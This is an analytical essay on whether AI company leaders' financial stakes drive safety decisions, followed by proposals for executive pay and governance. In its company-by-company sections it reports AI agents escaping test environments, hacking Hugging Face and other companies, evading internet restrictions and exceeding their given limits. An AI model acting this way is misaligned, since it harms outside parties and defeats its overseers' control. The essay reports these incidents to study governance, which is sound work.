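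A leader's stake in a company overstates their exposure to one AI model if the company has many other businesses. Semafor reports that SpaceX's satellite business makes all the company's money, while the AI arm lost $1.2 billion last year. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of SpaceX's value and delaying a model cuts the AI arm's value by 5%. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, the company would lose $8.75 billion and Musk about $3.7 billion. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amodei just under $1 billion. Musk would lose about four times as much as Amodei, although his percentage stake is more than 30 times larger.

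Musk also makes money from a rival. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That comes to $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. A slowdown at Anthropic could therefore cost him money too.

Zuckerberg's figures are approximate and come from Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. Like Musk, he can outvote all other shareholders combined. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so a delayed AI model would cost him less than the size of his stake suggests.

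Google is a poor test of whether Hassabis's own stake affects safety decisions. He co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014 and now runs it as an executive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't have to publish his shareholding because he is neither a director nor one of the top executives named in its filings. He also can't commit Google to a costly delay on his own. He answers to Alphabet's chief executive, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control more than half of Alphabet's votes.

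### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) for models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the hack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

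Outsiders can't reliably estimate what this cost. Brockman said OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reported, so the cost went well beyond two weeks of lost training. But the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, so any delay to its main product was short. No court or regulator had ordered the pause, but Altman said the hack had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which suggests he didn't see much choice.

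OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Because this promise had no end date, it was riskier for the business than the one in August. But observers don't seem to have expected a long halt. By late October, thezvi was already anticipating a new version of Astra.

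That month's other decision probably cost more. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier, and thezvi judged in October that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, so it was a bad time for OpenAI to give up a chance to compete for customers.

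This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But releasing the model also carried commercial risks. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts and files doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions, and another hack could have brought lawsuits, so a chief executive with a large stake in the company might have shelved the model too.

### Two explanations for a postponed listing

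Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026. With everything happening in safety, he said, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that a 2027 date had already surfaced in June, when the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Before that, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner.

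As Stan notes, the earlier accounts don't disprove the safety explanation. Altman may have had several reasons, and the July hack came after the first reports of a 2027 date. But waiting doesn't seem to have cost OpenAI's shareholders much. The company's valuation rose from $852 billion in the spring to $1.25 trillion in November. It also avoided publishing a prospectus while its safety record and Altman's investments were under scrutiny.

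Postponing a listing may spare the company from pressure to meet quarterly targets, which would make later pauses easier, but it doesn't by itself make any model safer. Since commercial and safety reasons both favoured waiting, the decision is weak evidence of what Altman would do when they conflict.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed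 non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the company and the OpenAI Foundation would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and those orders could matter much more.

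OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply is somewhat persuasive, since three rivals have reported similar hacks. The figure of 80 also comes from OpenAI's own reports, and a company that looked less carefully would report fewer incidents.

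No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right, a company whose chief executive held no equity still took serious risks to move fast. That would be evidence against relying on a waiver, but not against the idea that financial stakes matter, because Altman's colleagues and investors had a lot of money in OpenAI.

The suit and the investigation behind it also make OpenAI's later conduct harder to interpret. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena in October. On the day he sued, OpenAI announced that METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI models, would evaluate its models' safety, TheWrap reported. OpenAI may have planned these evaluations for months, but it would have had good legal reasons to arrange them whatever Altman owned.

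### Anthropic, from February to November

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specifies the safeguards the company should have before it develops more dangerous models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In February, a month after Amodei set out the 80% pledge, the company dropped that commitment for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the earlier versions, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so it presumably consulted them about this change too.

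The company gave up nothing measurable by making this change, and it avoided the risk of a very expensive pause. Critics can fairly say that the pledge didn't keep the founders from weakening a safety promise, though the trend didn't start with the pledge. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a 2023 promise to define the next level of risk, including detailed tests for warning signs, before reaching the current one. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

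The fear of losing the lead to a less careful company is an honest argument for the February change, but it is also convenient for seven people who each own billions of dollars of shares. It would also be convenient for Brockman and for Altman's ambitions.

Anthropic's summer pause closely resembles OpenAI's in August. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reports. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did not publish how much this cost. The two companies responded similarly to similar incidents even though their leaders had very different financial stakes, which suggests that the incidents influenced the decisions more than the stakes did.

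In September Amodei went further in public, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he cited the hack at Hugging Face and signs that AI was starting to speed up its own development. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. The rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments.

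Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These statements required almost nothing of the leaders, whose stakes were completely different, so they provide little evidence about whether money affects safety decisions. Alberto also notes that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before the listing. A warning about dangerous models could make Anthropic look responsible and powerful to investors, but it also invited regulation, which most companies try to avoid before selling shares.

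The prospectus, published in October, was less bold. thezvi, who read it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, complained that Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The Straits Times found some more concrete restraint in the draft. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic was short of computing power, so not building the generators may also have been good business.

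Anthropic then listed in November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU. The listing is weak evidence that the founders' shares made them less careful, because the money could pay for either faster development or a long pause. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing is similarly weak evidence of caution.

### A delay with no announced incident

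On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

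The delay bears directly on whether financial stakes drive safety decisions. If it lowered Anthropic's value by 1% from the offer price, each founder would lose almost $200 million on paper. The founders also had more to lose than earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put the company's value at $965 billion in May, compared with about $1.4 trillion at the offer price.

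Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for rivals, which went further than thezvi's reading of the prospectus would suggest.

Anyone who doubts Altman's reasons for postponing a listing should also doubt Amodei's reasons for postponing training. Training schedules slip for ordinary technical reasons, and a company that was going to be late anyway could call the delay a safety measure. Anthropic could also use the idle chips to serve customers. It announced the delay after its own listing, so the announcement couldn't reduce what it earned from selling its shares. Safety still seems more likely than not to have played a real part, because moving so many skilled people to other projects is expensive.

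thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His own verdict is that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its hand. That seems fair, and it would also be a reasonable description of OpenAI.

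In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mathur reported that Amodei proposed laws that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases. Such a law could delay Anthropic's own models, so supporting it is better evidence than a general call for coordination.

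### Meta, xAI and Google

Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. KTVU reports that one of Meta's Muse models hacked another company during a test in August, and that Meta blamed a configuration error.

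Zuckerberg's delay counts slightly against the idea that a large owner won't wait. It surprised people who thought Meta was in a hurry. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted Meta with OpenAI. But his explanation is no easier to check than Altman's or Amodei's, and Meta may also have wanted more time to improve a model that was behind its rivals'.

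In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reported, after resisting shareholder activists on the issue for years. Those shareholders wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg had enough voting control to outvote them. Anthropic's founders say they need control to protect safety from investors, but Meta's case shows that control can also let a founder overrule investors who care about safety.

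As of December 2026, xAI was not publicly known to have paused training or held back a model for safety at a clear cost. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, published in February, relays complaints from former employees. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution."

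A few unnamed people who have left a company aren't a fair sample of its staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have lost worried employees too. Still, xAI's record fits the prediction that a leader with a huge stake will give up little for safety. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Musk dislikes restrictions on what a chatbot can say and would still dislike them if he sold all his shares.

Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU. Later that month it announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and initially restricted access to it, Business Today reported. In late October, thezvi described Argon as still in its evaluation period. The slow disclosure suggests less caution than the restricted release does, and outsiders don't know how much Hassabis influenced either decision.

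### Comparing the decisions by one standard

The table covers the same questions for each company's delay. "Another reason" means a reason that could have led to the decision even if the leader cared only about the business.

| Decision | After an incident at the company? | Held back a model or training? | Another reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes | Yes, for two weeks | Legal risk |
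| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Yes | Legal and political risk |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | Customers want a model that obeys limits |
| OpenAI postponing its listing | Yes, though the 2027 date came first | No | A higher valuation |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Yes | Yes, for several weeks | Legal risk |
| Anthropic delaying training to January | No, according to Amodei | Yes, for at least six weeks | More chips for customers |
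| Meta delaying Muse | Possibly | Yes | More time to improve the model |

A simple count of the delays would rank OpenAI first, then Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The hypothesis predicts this exact order, since Altman has the smallest stake and Musk the largest. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

But that number is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody chose the measure in advance. Counting delays favors companies that had accidents to respond to, and OpenAI's accidents were the most serious. If the measure were the longest delay that didn't follow an incident, Anthropic would come first and the order would no longer match the leaders' stakes. The companies' positions in the race would also predict roughly the same order as the stakes do. OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest models and could wait with less risk of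 falling behind, while former xAI employees described their company as stuck trying to catch up.

We could learn little from a single decision, even a well-measured one. Suppose a leader with no shares would shelve an unreliable model 80% of the time, and a leader with a large stake would do so 60% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that a stake influenced a leader, and then saw the leader shelve the model, should raise the probability of no influence only to 57%. These percentages are invented, but the true difference may well be smaller, because most of the year's delays followed incidents that would have alarmed almost any executive.

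Changes within one company are more informative than comparisons between companies, because the leader, products and culture stay mostly the same. Altman's company allegedly ran dangerous tests with weak safeguards before the July hack, then paused twice and shelved a model. He had no direct stake in the company before or after the hack, so his equity can't explain the change. Anthropic's founders weakened a promise to pause in February, then accepted a delay they weren't forced into in November, when their shares were worth more, although the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite.

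These observations are evidence that personal stakes don't decide everything, but they don't show that stakes have no effect. Without the July hack, OpenAI might have been just as cautious or much less so. With smaller stakes, Anthropic's founders might have kept their promise in February or delayed training for six months instead of six weeks. xAI's record is some evidence that stakes do affect decisions, though Musk's views on safety measures seem to explain it at least as well as his shares do.

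A better test may come if the leaders' stakes change. Anthropic's founders can probably start giving away shares around May 2027, and OpenAI could still grant equity to Altman. Researchers could decide beforehand which decisions to count, then compare each company's conduct before and after the change. They would learn most from voluntary delays that clearly cost the company money, but there have been very few so far.

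## Arrangements that would bind more firmly

OpenAI's board could still offer Altman shares, and Anthropic's founders can lawfully keep the 80% they have pledged. The companies could rule out both outcomes. Governments, bank regulators and economists have been designing stricter limits for decades, and a board could write most of them into an executive's contract, though some would do much more for safety than others.

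### Giving up the shares and the votes

A founder can replace a revocable pledge with an irrevocable gift to a charity or trust, and can give up voting control of the company at the same time. Bosch, the German engineering company, has separated share ownership from voting rights since the 1960s. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares, while a separate trust casts nearly all the votes. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard's family gave 98% of the clothing company Patagonia to a nonprofit and the remaining 2%, which carried all the votes, to a trust. But family members and their advisers were to oversee that trust, so the family kept some control after giving away its shares.

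An Anthropic founder who wanted to do both would have to donate the shares without keeping proxies and also leave Founder LLC. The charity should then sell the shares quickly and buy a broad mix of investments, so that its budget no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. The lock-up prevents most transfers for now, but a founder could already sign a contract with a named charity, which could sue if the shares never arrived.

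The hard part is deciding who gets the votes. If the founders simply gave them up, investors would gain control. The founders could instead transfer the votes to trustees without shares, who could then win disputes they might now lose. The founders would have to trust the trustees with the company they built, so it is easy to see why they haven't done this. But for leaders who already own billions of dollars of shares, it would probably constrain them more than any other arrangement here.

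### What federal officials have to do

American law is much stricter with government officials than companies are with their chief executives. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that would affect their financial interests. Taking part includes giving advice and making recommendations. The statute also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation where the official is a director or trustee. Wilful violations can bring up to five years in prison. The law has exemptions for small holdings and doesn't cover the president or vice president.

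Under a rule like this, Altman could not have proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion or vouched for it to the board. A founder who gave shares to a charity and joined its board would still have a conflict of interest until the charity sold them.

Officials with large holdings usually have to sell, because otherwise they would have to stay out of too many decisions to do their jobs. Henry Paulson sold almost $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets an official who gets it before selling postpone the capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. On $1 billion of shares that cost almost nothing to acquire, the tax would be about $238 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%.

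AI executives can't get these certificates, so Congress would have to change the law to offer them the same relief. Selling would also take time. The seven Anthropic founders' remaining shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price, far more than the $81 billion the company raised in its record offering. An independent trustee could sell them gradually on a fixed schedule, so the founders couldn't choose when to sell.

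In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. Owners still remember what they put in, and under the federal rules, officials have a conflict over the original assets until the trustee has disposed of them. If a trust kept a founder's Anthropic shares, the founder would still know about them. A blind trust would also do little to address Altman's conflict over Helion, since a trustee would struggle to find a buyer for such a large stake, and Altman would probably hear about the sale.

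### A good salary and no shares

A company could pay its chief executive a high fixed salary and ban equity grants. Altman's position is already close to this. OpenAI could rule out a later grant by putting a ban in its charter or making a binding promise to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The ban would also have to cover outside investments in suppliers.

Alex Edmans, a finance professor, argued in City AM that capping executives' equity reduces their incentive to work productively. That worry is reasonable for hired managers at ordinary companies, but AI lab leaders don't seem to lack effort. Anthropic could also have afforded to pay Amodei's $18 million for 2025 entirely in cash, since that is about a thousandth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a fixed salary doesn't affect the shares a founder already owns, so it suits successors better than founders.

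### Pay that an executive can lose

Unlike fixed pay, deferred pay can give a leader a financial reason to avoid an accident. The company promises a sum years in advance and keeps it if serious harm emerges before the payment is due.

Suppose two executives at different companies are each deciding whether to release a model now or wait three months. Both companies' shares trade at $100. One executive has options to buy 2 million shares at $50 each, worth $100 million if used today. The other has $100 million of deferred pay, due in five years, which the company keeps if its models cause a major incident. Releasing now carries a 5% chance of such an incident, and waiting removes that risk. The share price rises to $110 if the release goes well, falls to $60 after an incident, and stays at $100 if the company waits.

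| Outcome of releasing now | Executive with options | Executive with deferred pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No incident (95%) | Gains $20 million | No change |
| Major incident (5%) | Loses $80 million | Loses $100 million |
| Average | Gains $15 million | Loses $5 million |

Deferred pay turns an average gain of $15 million into an average loss of $5 million. Of that $20 million difference, $19 million arises because the executive with deferred pay earns nothing extra when the release goes well. The other $1 million comes from the harsher penalty.

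Deferred pay also offers some protection against wishful thinking, because underestimating the risk can shrink an executive's financial reason to wait but can't create one to release. If both executives persuade themselves that the chance of an incident is only 0.5%, the one with options expects to gain $19.5 million from a release, while the one with deferred pay still expects to lose $0.5 million.

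Adding deferred pay to a large existing stake works much less well. The executive with options would need more than $300 million of deferred pay for waiting to be the better choice. With the same changes in share price, Amodei's $19.7 billion of shares would gain about $1.5 billion on average from an early release, and offsetting that would take nearly $30 billion of deferred pay. Even if he had to forfeit every share after an incident, he would still gain about $0.9 billion on average by releasing early, because a 95% chance of gaining 10% outweighs a 5% chance of losing everything. A penalty of this kind can work only if the founder first gives up the gains from a higher share price.

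### What happened when banks deferred bonuses

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators required banks to defer some bonus pay. Banks must hold back 40% of a senior risk-taker's bonus, or 60% of a bonus above £660,000, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks* (2025). In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period for top managers from seven years to four and let banks start paying deferred bonuses in the first year rather than the third. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says the changes bring Britain closer to other major jurisdictions. AI companies compete for staff at least as hard as banks do, so similar rules for them would probably come under the same pressure to loosen.

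Researchers don't know how much these rules achieved. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris examined pay at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. They found some signs that longer deferral went with higher total pay and a smaller deferred share of bonuses. When the European Union capped bonuses, banks raised salaries instead. In a blog post about the work, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) noted some evidence that the rules reduced banks' risk when regulators introduced them, but called the overall evidence limited.

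Banks may have paid more because executives value pay less when they have to wait for it. Research by PwC and the London School of Economics, reported in Institutional Investor's *Deferred bonuses may not reduce risk taking*, found that executives discount deferred pay, which weakens its effect. If the executive in the example values the $100 million at only $50 million, the average loss from an early release feels like $2.5 million.

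In the theoretical paper *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp conclude that moderate deferral of pay reliably improves risk management only if the banker has a good enough alternative to the job. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about the risks emerges. AI executives have excellent alternatives, so moderate deferral might work on them. But in the same model, very strict deferral backfires, so a board shouldn't assume that deferring pay for ten years is better than deferring it for four.

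### Making executives creditors

Some deferred pay already works like a loan to the company. Executives with a pension or deferred salary are owed a fixed sum later, but if the company goes bankrupt, they rank with other unsecured creditors and may get little. Economists call this inside debt. It should make executives more careful, because it loses value if the company fails but gains little if the company does very well.

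In *Pay Me Later*, Sundaram and Yermack (2007) studied chief executives' pensions at 237 large American companies and found that executives with a lot of inside debt, meaning money their company owed them, managed more conservatively. In a 2005 draft, they gave the example of Jack Welch, whom General Electric owed $170 million when he retired. They found that a company's value would have to fall 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations further before it defaulted when the chief executive's ratio of inside debt to equity exceeded the company's own debt-to-equity ratio.

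*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2010) examined 371 American banks and bank holding companies in the 2008 crisis, which was a harsher test. At the end of 2008, the average bank had an estimated 3.21% chance of defaulting within a year. The estimate was about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation increase in the chief executive's inside debt relative to equity in 2006. The lead banks of 36 of these companies failed between 2007 and 2011, and failure was less likely where the chief executive held more inside debt. This pattern is clearer than the one Fahlenbrach and Stulz found for options.

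But cautious banks may hire cautious people and offer them pensions. Bennett and colleagues tried to separate cause from selection by using factors that affect how much pay executives defer, including state income tax and the executive's age. They found the same result. Age is a doubtful choice, though, because older executives might be more careful whatever their pay. Inside debt seems likely to have some effect of its own, but probably a smaller one than the raw association.

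*Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) found that banks whose top managers held little inside debt lost more market value in the crisis, but had gained more before it. An AI company's shareholders might well object to inside debt if it meant giving up similar gains.

*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) uses a theoretical model to show why paying executives partly in company debt works better than a bonus that depends only on avoiding bankruptcy. An executive who holds debt recovers more if the company has more value left, and so still has a reason to limit the damage when it is in trouble. AI companies could copy this by making the amount an executive forfeits depend on the harm done. *Inside Debt* also concludes that executives should usually hold more equity than debt, to encourage effort. After its 2008 bailout, the insurer AIG instead tied 80% of executives' bonuses to the price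 of its bonds and 20% to its share price, according to Edmans.

The details of the contract can undo all this. Jackson and Honigsberg (2016) examined retirement pay for thousands of executives and found that many linked it to the share price and collected most of it immediately after leaving. On average they also got their money faster as the company became riskier, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (2014). AI executives' deferred pay should therefore stay at risk for years after they leave, since harm from a model could appear in that time.

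A more basic weakness of debt-like pay at an AI company is that it protects lenders, not the public. An accident that did $5 billion of damage to other people would hardly threaten the solvency of a company worth $1.4 trillion, but a very long pause might, given how much Anthropic owes for computing. A leader whose pension depended on Anthropic's survival could therefore fear a long pause more than an accident.

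Making the company pay for the harm it causes would reduce this problem. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing interest in strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He warns that this might not work and could discourage companies from releasing open models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at leading AI companies probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. It proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. Both proposals would leave executive pay arrangements unchanged but make the value of inside debt and shares more sensitive to harm suffered by other people.

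### Taking money back

A clawback recovers money that an executive has already received. American listed companies must have a clawback policy, but the rule only covers errors in the accounts. Microsoft (2026), for example, has to state on the cover of its annual report whether a restatement required it to consider recovering executives' bonuses. The rule would not require a company to recover anything if it sold a dangerous product but reported the revenue correctly.

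British rules for bankers are broader, with clawback periods of up to ten years, according to City AM's *Bank of England*. Badly designed clawbacks can encourage risk-taking, according to a Bank of England blog cited in the article. Researchers in a study publicised by Warwick Business School recommend penalising bad risk management rather than bad outcomes, because banks might otherwise become too cautious. An AI company following that advice would recover a bonus from an executive who skipped an agreed test, even if the model turned out to be harmless, but not from one who ran every test and whose model still caused harm.

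OpenAI's old exit agreements show that an AI company can write a severe forfeiture clause. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that Altman said the company had never used it. A similar clause could apply to executives who conceal an incident or mislead the board about a test.

It is easier to withhold pay than to recover it. An executive may have already spent the money, given it away or paid tax on it, and may fight the claim in court for years. Clawbacks therefore work best as a backup for deferred pay.

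### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft has tried linking executive pay to one kind of safety, cybersecurity. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into senior American officials' email through its systems, and a federal review board concluded that the company could have prevented the breach. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of each top executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus to reflect his responsibility. The board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million, but his total pay rose to about $79 million.

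The policy probably helped to signal what mattered. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security first among its three business priorities, and the company also made security part of ordinary employees' performance reviews. But hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025 to break into hundreds of organisations. Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without the bonuses, so these breaches don't show that the policy failed, but there is no good evidence yet that it worked.

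Safety bonuses would be far too small to influence a founder. A $5 million bonus is about half a percent of what Amodei would lose on paper if Anthropic's shares fell by 5%. It could matter much more to the managers who run safety tests and decide whether to report a worrying result, so an AI company might do better to offer the bonuses to them first.

### What could go wrong

People who earn money for hitting a safety target find ways to hit it without being safer. If OpenAI had paid bonuses for reporting fewer losses of control, staff might have logged far fewer than the 80 or so that California cites. Executives who would forfeit a large sum after an incident have a similar reason to hide one. Boards can reduce the problem by rewarding precautions that outsiders can check, such as giving independent testers six weeks with a model before release, and by punishing concealment more heavily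 than the incident itself. But a company can take all the required precautions and still make a careless decision.

Financial penalties work least well for the worst accidents. After a catastrophe there may be no company, no working court and nobody left to collect from. Deferred pay has some advantage because the executive never receives the money, but the threat of losing it adds little for someone who expects to die in the same disaster. Penalties should therefore apply to smaller failures that might lead to bigger ones. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a suitable trigger, since it did limited damage and revealed serious weaknesses in OpenAI's controls.

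The worry that strict limits would drive away capable leaders seems exaggerated, because people like Paulson sell fortunes in shares to take government jobs. A more serious worry is that the limits might leave the job to people who want power more than money, and Altman's own account of his motives makes this hard to dismiss. Companies that limit a leader's pay should therefore limit the leader's power as well, for example by giving trustees the votes. However, Bennett and colleagues suggest that executives who accept a lot of inside debt may be less inclined to take risks in the first place. If so, offering deferred pay and no shares might put off the candidates a safety-minded board would least want to hire.

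These arrangements work only if someone is willing to enforce them. A board that likes its chief executive can decide that an incident wasn't "major", and staff and investors may quickly defend a popular one, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. A contract could overcome some of this reluctance by having an independent trustee hold the deferred money and release it only after an outside panel confirms that no serious incident occurred. The executive would then lose the money by default, without the board having to act.
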